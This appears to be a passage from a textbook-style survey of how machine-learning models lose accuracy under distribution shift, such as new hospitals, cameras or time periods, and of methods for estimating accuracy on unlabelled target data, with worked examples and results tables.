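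## Accuracy in the field: new places, populations and times

When a hospital adopts a network trained elsewhere, the scanner, the patients and the habits of the doctors who supply the labels may all differ at once. Researchers can't set the size of such a shift, but they can collect labels afterwards and measure how much accuracy the network loses in real use. Field data are less useful for estimating how often such losses occur, because researchers tend to build benchmarks from cases in which networks fail.

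### New cameras and new hospitals

In *WILDS* (2020), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues assembled ten datasets whose target data come from different places, people or periods than the source data. They included a dataset only if a standard network did much worse on the target data, so the drops in all ten don't show how common such drops are.

One dataset contains about 203,000 photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras. Koh and colleagues randomly assigned the cameras to training or testing and trained a ResNet-50 to name the species in each photograph. Its accuracy was 75.7% on new photographs from the training cameras and 71.6% on photographs from the test cameras. Macro F1, which averages the F1 score over all species so that rare and common species count equally, fell from 47.0 to 31.0. Someone monitoring rare animals would greatly underestimate the problem if they looked only at the four-point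 drop in accuracy.

The researchers had set aside another group of new cameras for choosing the network's settings. Although cameras were assigned to the two groups at random, the network's accuracy was nine percentage points lower on this group than on the test cameras, at 62.7%, while its macro F1 was higher, at 37.4. Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in which species appear and how many photographs are empty.

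Another dataset, Camelyon17, contains small image patches from 50 slides of lymph node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to detect tumour in the centre of a patch, and half of the patches have tumour there. Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a common type of image network, on patches from three of the hospitals. The network's accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the training slides, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, which the researchers had chosen for testing because its patches looked the most different.

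This ordering fits the idea that a larger shift lowers accuracy more, but two hospitals would fall into the expected order half the time by chance. The figure for the fourth hospital is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used its data to decide when to stop training. At the fifth hospital, the accuracy of ten networks that differed only in their random seeds had a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

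### Harmful shifts and harder data

The accuracy drop is the difference between a network's results on two sets of test data, and one set may be harder than the other. Koh and colleagues give the example of counting wheat heads in photographs of fields. If farmers in the target region plant more densely, the heads are harder to tell apart, and even a network trained in that region would make more mistakes. To isolate the effect of the shift, they recommend keeping the test data fixed and changing the training data. When they moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. At least 11.9 points of the loss therefore came from the shift rather than the difficulty of the slides.

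The two ways of measuring a loss can give completely different results. Koh and colleagues also trained convolutional networks to predict where the protein MAX binds to DNA in different types of cell. They scored the networks by average precision, which is high if the network ranks true binding sites above other sites.

| Target cells | Score on source cells | Score on target cells | Target score of a network trained on target cells |
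|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 68.3 | 45.0 | 57.6 |
| K562, a leukaemia cell line | 59.2 | 63.6 | 75.9 |

The network scores 23.3 points lower on liver cells than on the source data, and 4.4 points higher on K562 cells. But it falls short of a network trained on the target cells by nearly the same amount in both cases, 12.6 and 12.3 points. The K562 cells are easier to predict, which hides the harm from the shift. A distance between source and target inputs doesn't measure how hard the target is to predict, so it could predict the harm of a shift perfectly and still forecast accuracy poorly.

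A model can be less accurate on one group for reasons other than distribution shift. Koh and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is not a neural network in the usual sense, on records of police stops in New York to predict whether a stopped pedestrian was carrying a weapon. When the model was set to find 60% of all weapons, 36.2% of the white pedestrians it flagged had one, compared with 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged. A model trained only on Black pedestrians did no better for them, at 13.1%. More than 90% of the stops involved Black or Hispanic people, so the model did not lack examples of them. The researchers suspect that the records for some groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

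### Two outside hospitals, one loss

In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) used the same five hospitals to test whether the size of an input shift indicates a loss of accuracy. They tested PathGen-CLIP, a network trained on 1.6 million captioned pathology images, none of them from Camelyon17. It classifies a patch by comparing the image with two sentences, one describing a tumour patch and one describing a normal patch, and picking the closer match. Guan and Zhou didn't adjust the network to any of the hospitals.

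Guan and Zhou treated the first three hospitals, which share a type of scanner, as the reference. The fourth and fifth each use a different scanner. They drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each of these two hospitals and measured each batch's distance from the reference in the network's features. They then divided each distance by the typical distance between the reference data and random batches drawn from it. A value of 25 means a shift 25 times as large as ordinary sampling variation.

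| Measure | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, relative to baseline | about 25 | about 25 |
| Wasserstein distance, relative to baseline | about 25 | about 25 |
| Mahalanobis distance, relative to baseline | about 130 | about 270 |
| Discriminator AUC, relative to baseline | about 2 | about 2 |
| Change in tumour classification AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far data lie from the centre of the reference data, relative to the spread of the features. The discriminator's baseline AUC is about 0.5, so twice that value means nearly perfect separation. The AUC in the last row measures how well the network itself separates tumour patches from normal ones.

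All four measures showed a large shift at both the fourth and fifth hospitals, but the network got much worse only at the fourth. At the fifth, it did slightly better than on the reference data, although the Mahalanobis distance was twice as large as at the fourth. An alarm based on any of these measures would therefore have been a false alarm at the fifth hospital.

The 20 batches make the evidence look stronger than it is. Each hospital contributed only ten slides, and every batch reuses patches from them, so the experiment in effect compares two hospitals. Guan and Zhou also measured the shift from the reference hospitals, not from PathGen-CLIP's training data. If that data included many images from scanners like the fifth hospital's, the hospital may have been close to the training data. The result is a serious problem for monitoring with a reference set, which is often the only option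 when a company keeps its training data private. It is weaker evidence against using distance from the training data to predict accuracy.

The DenseNet that Koh and colleagues trained did worse at the fifth hospital than at the fourth, while PathGen-CLIP did much worse at the fourth than at the fifth. Any distance between the images is the same for both networks, so ranking these two hospitals by their distance from the first three cannot give the right order for both networks. One study reports accuracy and the other AUC, but the difference in metric is unlikely to explain a reversal this large.

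The network's outputs were more informative. Its tumour probabilities clustered near 0.5 at the fourth hospital and stayed well away from it at the fifth. Guan and Zhou measure this with an index equal to twice the average distance of the probabilities from 0.5. The index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the fourth hospital and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the fifth. It moved in the same direction as the AUC at both hospitals, but the size of its change was a poor guide, since the AUC changed less at the fifth hospital, where the index changed more.

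### Real shifts that cost little

Koh and colleagues also describe real shifts that they left out of their benchmark because standard models lost little or no accuracy. One task was to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, appeared in pictures taken from cars. A classifier trained on pictures from New York was 87.9% accurate on other New York pictures and 86.9% accurate on pictures from California. Another, trained on a mixture of pictures from daytime and other times, was 87.1% accurate on that mixture and 89.7% accurate on pictures taken outside daytime.

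Darkness changes nearly every pixel, but it did not lower accuracy here. Koh and colleagues note that other researchers found worse results at night when a network had to draw a box around each object or trace its outline. They suggest that a network can recognise a car from its tail lights without being able to locate its edges. The loss of accuracy from a shift therefore depends on the network's task, even when the pictures are the same.

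Product reviews gave a similar result. The researchers trained BERT, a language network, to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews written between 2000 and 2013. It was 76.0% accurate on reviews from 2014 to 2018, about the same as on its training reviews. Networks trained on reviews from the later years were at most 1.1 percentage points more accurate on them in any year. New product categories sometimes caused larger losses, and broader training data usually reduced them. For example, adding three categories to a training set of book reviews raised accuracy on garden products from 75.5% to 79.7%.

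### Distance alarms on tables

Nguyen and colleagues tested TabPFN and TabICL, two recent neural networks for data kept in tables, such as those with a row for each patient or customer. The networks' developers trained them in advance on millions of synthetic tables. A user gives the network a table of labelled examples together with new rows, and it predicts the labels of the new rows without further training. The source is therefore the user's labelled table.

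The team examined 14 shifts, some natural and some constructed. Seven involve ordinary tables, and the other seven involve images or text that a separate network first turns into rows of numbers. The team called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points, which is about the largest difference that sampling error could plausibly produce with 1,280 examples. By this standard, seven shifts were harmful and seven were benign. Because the team chose the datasets, this split is not an estimate of how often shifts cause harm in practice. The cutoff also classes a loss of 4.5 points as benign, although a hospital might find a loss that large unacceptable.

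Nguyen and colleagues then gave 15 existing detectors batches of 128 unlabelled rows. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 5% of unshifted batches. The table gives the share of shifted batches that two distance-based detectors and the team's own method, CALD, flagged. A negative drop means accuracy rose.

| Shift | Accuracy drop (points) | MMD | Nearest-neighbour distance | CALD with TabICL |
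|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | −9.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Diabetes readmission | −2.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews | 1.5 | 34% | 22% | 13% |
| Credit default | 2.8 | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| Bank marketing | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Camelyon17 tissue | 8.9 | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 12.4 | 68% | 10% | 99% |
| Heart disease | 15.6 | 100% | 99% | 71% |
| Forest cover type | 83.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

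The nearest-neighbour distance raised an alarm on every batch of the income data, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points, but on only a tenth of the batches from the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set, where accuracy fell by 12.4 points. It was one of the better predictors in the experiments with generated images and with monkey neurons, but those experiments varied one kind of shift at a time, whereas here the kind of shift changes from row to row. MMD missed fewer harmful shifts, but it raised an alarm on every batch for five of the seven benign shifts.

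Nguyen and colleagues explain the false alarms by looking at where the network makes mistakes. Let M be the set of inputs that it gets wrong. If the right answers stay the same, then

accuracy drop = Q(M) − P(M)

where P(M) and Q(M) are the shares of source and target inputs that fall in M. Suppose a bank's network is wrong about 10% of customers. If 40% of its customers are replaced by different ones whom it also classifies correctly, the total variation can be as high as 0.4, but accuracy stays at 90%. If only 5% are replaced, but the newcomers all fall in M and the people who left did not, the total variation can be as low as 0.05, but accuracy drops to 85%. A distance counts every change in the customers, while accuracy depends only on changes that cross the border of M. Nobody can locate that border in the target data without labels.

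CALD tries to avoid this problem by retraining the last part of the network for a few steps to stay correct on some labelled source examples while contradicting its earlier predictions on the new batch. These aims conflict if the new batch resembles the source. If they hardly conflict, CALD raises an alarm. Of all the methods compared, it best balanced raising alarms when it should and staying silent when it should, but it still raised an alarm on every batch of the bank and diabetes data. When the researchers shifted artificial data in a harmless direction, CALD ignored a small shift but raised alarms at larger ones, so it too responds partly to distance. The results probably overstate CALD's performance somewhat, because the researchers chose the learning rate for each dataset using data they already knew to be shifted. They report similar average results with a fixed rate.

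### Networks that grow old

Data also shift over time without anyone choosing it, because fashions, medical treatments and news stories change while a network stays the same. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained networks on earlier data and tested them on later data in six tasks. The networks included a DenseNet for satellite images and DistilBERT, a small language network, for headlines and paper titles. All scores are accuracies except the one for predicting deaths in hospital, which is an AUC multiplied by 100.

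| Task | Training period | Later period | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of pupils in school yearbook photographs | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Topic of news headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Field of research papers, from their titles | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

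The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the six drops in its table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores. Like Koh and colleagues, the team looked for datasets with large losses, and it also looked for gradual losses. The benchmark therefore can't show that networks usually lose accuracy over time, or that the loss is usually gradual.

The number of years since training is a measure of shift size that requires no data, but it predicts the loss of accuracy poorly across tasks. The headline classifier lost nine points within about three years of the end of its training period, while the yearbook classifier lost twice as much over four decades. Even within a task, accuracy doesn't always fall as more years pass. The yearbook networks, trained on photographs from before 1970, did better on photographs from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986. Their accuracy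 averaged 79.5% over the whole later period but was only 63.1% in the worst year. On the satellite images and hospital records, performance did decline with time.

Giving more weight to recent data should help if the age of the training data is the main problem. Yao and colleagues tried this by training networks on one period after another, so that the last periods had the most influence. Accuracy rose from 45.9% to 50.3% on paper titles but fell from 54.1% to 44.3% on satellite images. Such training can also erase what a network learned from useful older examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age.

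Accuracy averaged over the whole world can hide most of the loss in accuracy. Koh and colleagues used the same collection of satellite images and reported accuracy for the worst region. On their later test images, a network correctly classified 55.3% of those from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. This gap between regions appeared only on images from later years, so testing on new places alone or new years alone would not have revealed the full loss.

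According to Yao and colleagues, *Mind the Gap* (2021) found that neural language models are also worse at predicting text from after their training period, and that their predictions get worse as more time passes. The paper argues that researchers should test models on text written after the training period, because people will use them on text that hasn't been written yet. A random split of old documents can't test this, since it puts text from the same months into both the training and the test set.

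Sudden failures are harder to study than gradual decline because they require frequent measurements. Yao and colleagues describe a system that estimated flu cases from web searches. It did remarkably well in 2008 but predicted twice the actual number of cases in 2013. Results from two dates can't show whether its accuracy declined over five years or dropped in one season. The hospital records in their own benchmark can't reliably show this either, because they give only a three-year period for each admission to protect patients' privacy. A sudden failure within a period would look like part of a slow decline.

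### Which change caused the loss

With labels from the field, we can count a network's mistakes but can't tell whether the inputs changed or the right answers did. Some datasets contain clear cases of concept shift, in which the right answers changed. Yao and colleagues note that papers about attacks on neural networks used to belong mostly to computer security and later became common in machine learning. A network that learned the old convention will misclassify a new paper even if the paper's title could have appeared in the training set. In the DNA task, the same sequence can bind a protein in one kind of cell and not in another. A network given only the sequence could not adjust for this, so Koh and colleagues also gave theirs a measurement from each cell type.

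With labels from both source and target, researchers can estimate how much of a loss the measured inputs explain. Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients are easy cases, on which a network has 95% accuracy, and 20% are hard cases, on which it has 70%. Its overall accuracy is 90%. At two other hospitals it is 82%. The first of these has 52% hard cases, and applying the original accuracies to its mix gives

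95% × 0.48 + 70% × 0.52 = 82%

so the change in the mix explains the whole loss. The other has the same mix as the source, so the same calculation predicts 90%. Its loss arose because accuracy on hard cases fell from 70% to 30%. If "easy" and "hard" are all that anyone has recorded, this loss is as invisible in the inputs as the flipped cat and dog labels were.

Even then, the hospital could not be sure that the right answers had changed. Its hard cases might include a rarer disease that the records don't distinguish, in which case the inputs changed in a way nobody measured. If doctors have begun to define the disease differently, the network needs new labels, but if the records omit a relevant symptom, the hospital could start recording it.

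## Estimating accuracy on new data without labels

Separating these causes requires confirmed diagnoses from both hospitals, and the second hospital in the opening example has few of its own. It has the network, labelled X-rays from the first hospital and unlabelled X-rays from its own patients. Researchers have proposed many ways to estimate accuracy from these. To test a method, they hide the target labels, compute the estimate and compare it with the true accuracy. They usually score the method by the average size of its error in percentage points. This tests predictability more strictly than a correlation does, because researchers must produce the estimate before they see the target labels.

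### Learning the relation from altered images

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, tried to learn how accuracy depends on distance by treating each of many datasets as one example. To make these datasets, they cut the objects out of labelled source images, pasted them onto random pieces of other photographs, and applied three of six alterations, such as rotation or a change of brightness. The labels still held, so they could compute a network's accuracy on every altered copy. They made 3,000 copies of the MNIST test set and 1,600 copies of a set of photographs from the COCO collection, in 12 classes such as bird, bus and dog.

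Across these copies, accuracy tended to fall as the Fréchet distance from the training data grew, with a rank correlation of about −0.91. Deng and Zheng fitted a straight line from the distance to accuracy. They also trained a small neural network to predict accuracy from the distance, the mean of each feature and a condensed version of the covariance matrix. They then tested both predictors on real datasets. The table also shows a much simpler estimate, the share of predictions with a confidence above 70%.

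| Target data | True accuracy | Line on Fréchet distance | Network on feature statistics | Share with confidence above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, house numbers | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% | 10.1% |
| USPS, handwritten digits | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% | 43.6% |
| PASCAL photographs | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% | 88.3% |
| Caltech photographs | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% | 93.3% |
| ImageNet photographs | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% | 90.2% |

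The line underestimated accuracy on the Caltech photographs by 13.6 points. These pictures show one prominent object against a plain background, which makes them easy to classify but very unlike the cluttered scenes in COCO, so accuracy was high despite the large distance. The predictor that also received the feature statistics, and so had information about how the data differed as well as by how much, was only 4 points too low. Deng and Zheng suggest that some of its training copies had plain backgrounds too, so it could learn that this kind of distance lowers accuracy very little.

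When the researchers edited the three photograph collections with alterations not used to fit either predictor, the line still predicted accuracy well on six of the nine edited sets, but again failed on the three Caltech versions. There were only five original test sets, though, and one was not entirely new to the classifier, which had earlier been trained on ImageNet. Deng and Zheng also acknowledge that the method assumes real variation resembles the alterations. If a target dataset contained entirely different classes, the predictors would still return accuracy estimates, which would be incorrect.

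Counting confident predictions gave the best estimates for the photographs and the worst for the digits. The estimates also depended heavily on the confidence cutoff. Raising it from 70% to 90% increased the typical estimation error on the photographs from 1.5 to 7.0 points. Testing cutoffs on the target data to find the best one isn't possible without labels.

### From artificial shifts to natural ones

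The opening section described how Guillory and colleagues fitted lines to predict the accuracy drop from the Fréchet distance. These lines were much worse at predicting the drop on natural shifts than on artificial ones. The researchers tested several other estimators in the same way. They fitted each line on one group of corruptions (noise, weather effects and digital alterations such as compression), then tested it on a second group (mainly blurs) and on natural shifts. The natural shifts were three versions of the rebuilt ImageNet test set, a set of video frames, a set of sketches and a set of other artistic renditions. They kept ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a network had misclassified them, separate.

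The first row of the table shows the error of someone who assumes that accuracy doesn't change, which is simply the average accuracy drop.

| Estimate | Second group of corruptions | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drop | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |
| Line on discriminator AUC | 4.2 | 20.7 | 94.0 |
| Line on Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
| Line on MMD | 4.9 | 10.4 | 73.8 |
| Average confidence | 7.5 | about 9 | 47.6 |
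| Difference of confidences, no line | 4.3 | 7.2 | 47.4 |
| Line on difference of confidences | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.8 |

On the corruptions, every distance in the table predicted accuracy better than average confidence, but on natural shifts none did. The lines fitted to Fréchet distance and MMD still had half the error of assuming no drop in accuracy on natural shifts, so distance was informative. But a hospital could have done slightly better by using the network's average confidence, which requires no fitting.

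The discriminator did worst, even though its score correlated more strongly with the accuracy drop across the natural shifts than the Fréchet distance or MMD did. That correlation comes from a line fitted to the natural results after they are known, whereas the estimator had to use a line fitted to the corruptions, which had the wrong slope for natural images. A distance can therefore correlate strongly with accuracy in a published plot and still give useless forecasts. With the proxy A-distance in place of the AUC, the average error on ImageNet-A was 110.9 points, which is possible only if the line gives accuracies below 0% or above 100%.

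Distance was the better predictor when the researchers fitted the lines on natural shifts and tested them on corruptions. The Fréchet distance had average errors of 5.6 and 4.5 points on the two groups, compared with 7.0 and 9.6 for the difference of confidences. For two of the eight corruptions in the second group, both blurs, the difference of confidences also gave worse estimates than plain average confidence. But developers can make as many labelled corruptions as they like and usually lack labelled natural data, so in practice they need to fit the lines on corruptions and predict accuracy on natural shifts, and distance did badly in that direction.

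### Three estimates from the same confidences

Suppose a network has an accuracy of 80% on held-out source data and an average confidence of 85% there. On the target data its average confidence is 70%. Taken at face value, this predicts an accuracy of 70%. The difference of confidences assumes instead that accuracy falls by as many points as confidence does:

estimated accuracy = 80% − (85% − 70%) = 65%

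This corrects for the network's five points of overconfidence on the source, but assumes that it is equally overconfident on the target. The version with a fitted line uses other shifts to estimate how much accuracy changes for each point of change in confidence, instead of assuming that it changes by one point.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, which solves the problem of choosing the cutoff by setting it on the source. The cutoff t is the value for which

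share of source examples with confidence below t = error rate on the source

and the estimate is the share of target examples with confidence above t. Suppose the network's confidences on ten source examples are 99, 98, 97, 95, 93, 90, 86, 80, 62 and 50%, which average 85%. The network gets two of the ten wrong, so two confidences must fall below the cutoff, and 70% will do. On ten target examples, the confidences are 97, 93, 90, 86, 82, 81, 52, 45, 40 and 34%, which average 70%. Six are above the cutoff, so the estimated accuracy is 60%.

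The method only requires the number of examples below the cutoff to match the number of errors, on both the source and the target data. The two source examples below the cutoff need not be the two that the network got wrong. The method also ignores changes in confidence that don't cross the cutoff. If the six high confidences on the target all fell to 71%, the estimate would still be 60%, while the estimates from the other two methods would fall.

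The same outputs give estimates of 70%, 65% and 60%, and there is no way to tell from the outputs which is closest. Each method is right if its assumption about how confidence and errors change together holds. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can be right for every shift.

### Matching the class frequencies

Another estimator uses the class frequencies in the source data. It treats each source label as a fully confident prediction, then pairs the network's outputs on the target data with such labels so that the average distance between them is as small as possible, keeping the classes as frequent as they were in the source. This is the optimal transport problem behind the Wasserstein distance, applied to predictions instead of images. The resulting average distance is the estimated error rate.

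Suppose half the source images show cats and half show dogs, and a network assigns four target images cat probabilities of 90%, 90%, 80% and 60%. It predicts "cat" every time, with an average confidence of 80%. The method assigns two of the images to each class, to match the source, and gives each assignment a penalty of one minus the network's probability for that class. The total penalty is lowest when the last two images are assigned to "dog". The penalties are then 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.4, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. This is lower than the average confidence because it accounts for the network predicting "cat" more often than cats appear in the source data. But if three of the four target images really are cats, the network's accuracy is 75% and the estimate is too low. The method should therefore do badly when class frequencies change.

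### How large the errors are

Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, compared these estimators on far more shifts than earlier trials did. They used 259 existing networks for ImageNet and trained 18 or 30 for each of the other tasks. The table gives the average error in points for some of the shifts.

| Source and target | Difference of confidences | Optimal transport | Thresholded confidence |
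|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted versions | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet, rebuilt test set | 4.9 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Satellite images, later years and other regions | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Wildlife cameras, other sites | 8.1 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| Camelyon17 tissue, other hospital | 7.6 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet, sketches | 19.3 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Living17, new subtypes of animal | 21.1 | 19.0 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-A | 38.7 | 31.7 | 26.8 |
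| Photographs, paintings and cartoons (PACS) | 55.4 | 12.6 | 46.0 |
| MNIST, house numbers (SVHN) | 61.4 | 15.2 | 49.5 |

The best estimates are off by one or two percentage points for mild shifts, which is good enough for most purposes, but the thresholded method can be off by almost fifty for severe ones. A hospital that has no labels also doesn't know how severe its shift is. The results therefore support the claim that accuracy can be predicted from the network's outputs as long as the shift resembles those on which the estimator has worked.

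In the Living17 row, all three methods were wrong by about 20 points, even though the images are ordinary photographs. The classes are broad groups of animals, and the target contains subtypes that were absent from the source, as if a network had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others. The same difficulty may arise at a new hospital if its patients have a different variant of the disease.

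Roschewitz and Glocker found that optimal transport did much better than the other two methods under the most severe shifts, such as the one from MNIST to house numbers. It is slow on large test sets, because the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of test examples. Estimating the accuracy of one large ImageNet network took over 3,500 seconds on their processor.

### Confidence that stays high

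The large errors come from networks that remain confident while their accuracy falls. Developers can correct overconfidence on the source data with temperature scaling. This divides the network's class scores by a single number, the temperature, before the network converts them into probabilities. With two classes, a gap of 3 between the scores gives a confidence of 95%. At a temperature of 2, the gap becomes 1.5 and the confidence falls to 82%, but the predicted class stays the same. Developers choose the temperature using labelled source data, so it may not suit the target data.

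In the trial by Roschewitz and Glocker, the difference of confidences misestimated accuracy on the house numbers by an average of 61 points. They had applied temperature scaling to every network, so average confidence on the source roughly matched accuracy there, and the method gave nearly the same estimate as average confidence on the target. An estimate can be 61 points too low only if the true accuracy is at least 61%, and the digit network of Deng and Zheng scored 25.5% on the same data. If the networks in the trial did about as badly, most of these errors were overestimates, because confidence did not fall as far as accuracy.

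Deng and Zheng's network, however, had a confidence above 70% on only a tenth of the house numbers. Both studies trained on the same digits and tested on the same photographs, so an estimator that works for one network may give wrong estimates for another.

Guillory and colleagues cite a large comparison by Ovadia and colleagues (2019), *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, as evidence that methods for improving calibration seldom give well-calibrated networks under distribution shift. The best method in that comparison was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks. In their own experiments, Guillory and colleagues estimated the accuracy of a single ResNet-101 from the difference of confidences, which corrects for the network's known overconfidence on the source data. This estimate was closer than one made for an ensemble of five networks from the ensemble's own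 predictions.

On natural shifts, nearly all the confidence-based estimates of Guillory and colleagues were still too optimistic, and the errors were larger when accuracy fell further. A hospital relying on such an estimate would therefore overestimate its network's accuracy most when the network is least accurate.

### Agreement between networks

If two networks with the same design and training data, but different random starting weights, give the same answer to 82% of the target inputs, one can take 82% as an estimate of their accuracy. This avoids confidence altogether. Suppose that out of 100 images both networks are right about 70, exactly one is right about 12, both give the same wrong answer to 12, and they give different wrong answers to the remaining 6. They agree on 82 images, but their average accuracy is 70 + 12/2 = 76%. In general,

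agreement − average accuracy = share with the same wrong answer − ½ × share where exactly one is right

The estimate is exact only if these two terms cancel. When both networks have learned the same misleading shortcut, they make the same mistakes, and agreement overstates accuracy. In the trial by Roschewitz and Glocker, agreement differed from accuracy by an average of 34.6 points for digit-recognition networks tested on house numbers, and by 42.4 points for networks trained on photographs and tested on other kinds of images.

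Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when many networks' source and target accuracies lie on a line, on the probit scale described earlier, the source and target agreements of pairs of networks do too. The two lines have almost the same slope and intercept. Since agreement requires no labels, one can fit the agreement line on unlabelled target data and use it as the accuracy line. This seems to work only for neural networks. Other classifiers can also produce an agreement line, but its slope and intercept don't match those of the accuracy line.

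For the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A source accuracy of 90% has a probit of 1.28, so the line gives 0.857 × 1.28 − 0.205 = 0.89, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 81.4% on the rebuilt set. The true accuracy line, which requires target labels, has a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216. It gives 80.6%, so the estimate is 0.8 percentage points too high.

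The method can give wrong estimates, as it does on CIFAR-10.2, a second reproduction of CIFAR-10. For a network with 90% source accuracy, the agreement line predicts 80.2% accuracy on this test set, while the accuracy line gives 75.7%. Baek and colleagues present the fit of the agreement line as a way to check, without labels, whether to trust the estimates. The agreement line fitted almost perfectly here, with an R² of 0.996, so the check would not have revealed that the estimate was 4.5 points too high.

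The full method also uses how often the network being evaluated agrees with each of the others, so it requires at least three networks. Baek and colleagues compared the method with thresholded confidence and average confidence.

| Target data | Agreement lines | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 8.2 |
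| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Camelyon17 tissue | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 |
| Wildlife cameras | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 |

Baek and colleagues claim in their introduction that errors are at most two points wherever agreement lies on a line, but the CIFAR-10.2 result is an exception. On the tissue and wildlife images, neither accuracy nor agreement lay on a clear line, and users could have taken the poor fit as a warning. The method still did better than thresholded confidence on both, but the researchers do not know why.

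Thresholded confidence was off by 11.9 points on the tissue images here and by 6.9 points in the trial by Roschewitz and Glocker. The two teams tested different networks and slightly different versions of the method. So the error measured in one trial is only a rough guide to the error another developer should expect, even with the same estimator and the same hospitals.

Agreement lines are more practical for developers than for hospitals, which normally have one finished network and cannot train others. Developers can reduce the computation by using copies of one network saved at different stages of its training. When Baek and colleagues did this, their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and 3.6 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test set.

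### Distance for individual inputs

Distance was more useful when researchers measured it for individual inputs and combined it with the network's outputs. Roschewitz and Glocker noticed a cluster of tissue images in the features of a network trained on Camelyon17. It contained few images from the source hospitals and many from the target hospital, and the network misclassified most of them. A confident prediction in such a region deserves less trust than an equally confident one elsewhere.

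Their distance check computes the average distance from an input's features to those of its 25 nearest training examples:

d(x) = (1/25) Σ ‖f(x) − f(xₖ)‖

Here f gives the features and the sum runs over the 25 neighbours xₖ. The distance cutoff is set so that 99% of held-out source inputs fall below it. The combined method predicts that the network is right about an input only if the confidence is above the confidence cutoff and the distance is below the distance cutoff. If 820 of 1,000 target inputs pass the confidence test but 100 of those are too far away, the estimate drops from 82% to 72%. The best version uses a separate distance cutoff for each predicted class, because some classes form tighter clusters than others.

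These class-specific cutoffs reduced the average error of thresholded confidence from 49.5 to 16.0 points for digit networks on house numbers, from 26.8 to 18.0 on ImageNet-A, and from 6.1 to 3.3 on sketches. Roschewitz and Glocker report a median reduction of 30% over all their tasks. Adding the check to simple agreement between two networks gave a median reduction of 13%.

Adding the check reduced the error in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Because the check can only lower an estimate, this is indirect evidence that thresholded confidence usually overestimated accuracy. The exception was the wildlife cameras, where the error rose from 7.2 to 9.1 points. Roschewitz and Glocker attribute this increase to unrepresentative held-out source data, which the check uses to set its distance cutoffs. The check also rejects 1% of source inputs by design, so its estimate can be up to one point too low even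 without any shift.

These results show that distance contains information that confidence lacks. They still don't support the idea that the distance between two datasets determines accuracy, because the method also needs the network's predictions and its accuracy on the source data, and errors of 14 to 18 points remained on some shifts.

A different way to use distance for single inputs is to reweight the source data. Under covariate shift, the target accuracy is

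E[w(x) × c(x)], with w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

where the average runs over source inputs and c(x) is 1 if the network is right about x and 0 if it is wrong. Inputs that are more common in the target than in the source count for more. In the earlier example of animal images, accuracy was 95% by day and 60% by night, and the share of night images rose from 10% to 70%. The weight is 0.7/0.1 = 7 for night images and 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 for day images, so the estimate is

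0.9 × 0.33 × 95% + 0.1 × 7 × 60% = 70.5%

which is the true target accuracy. No confidence is involved, so overconfidence can do no harm. In practice nobody knows p and q for images, but a discriminator can supply the ratio. If it trains on equally many source and target inputs and gives a particular input a probability s of coming from the target, the weight is s/(1 − s). A night image would get a probability of 87.5% and therefore a weight of 7.

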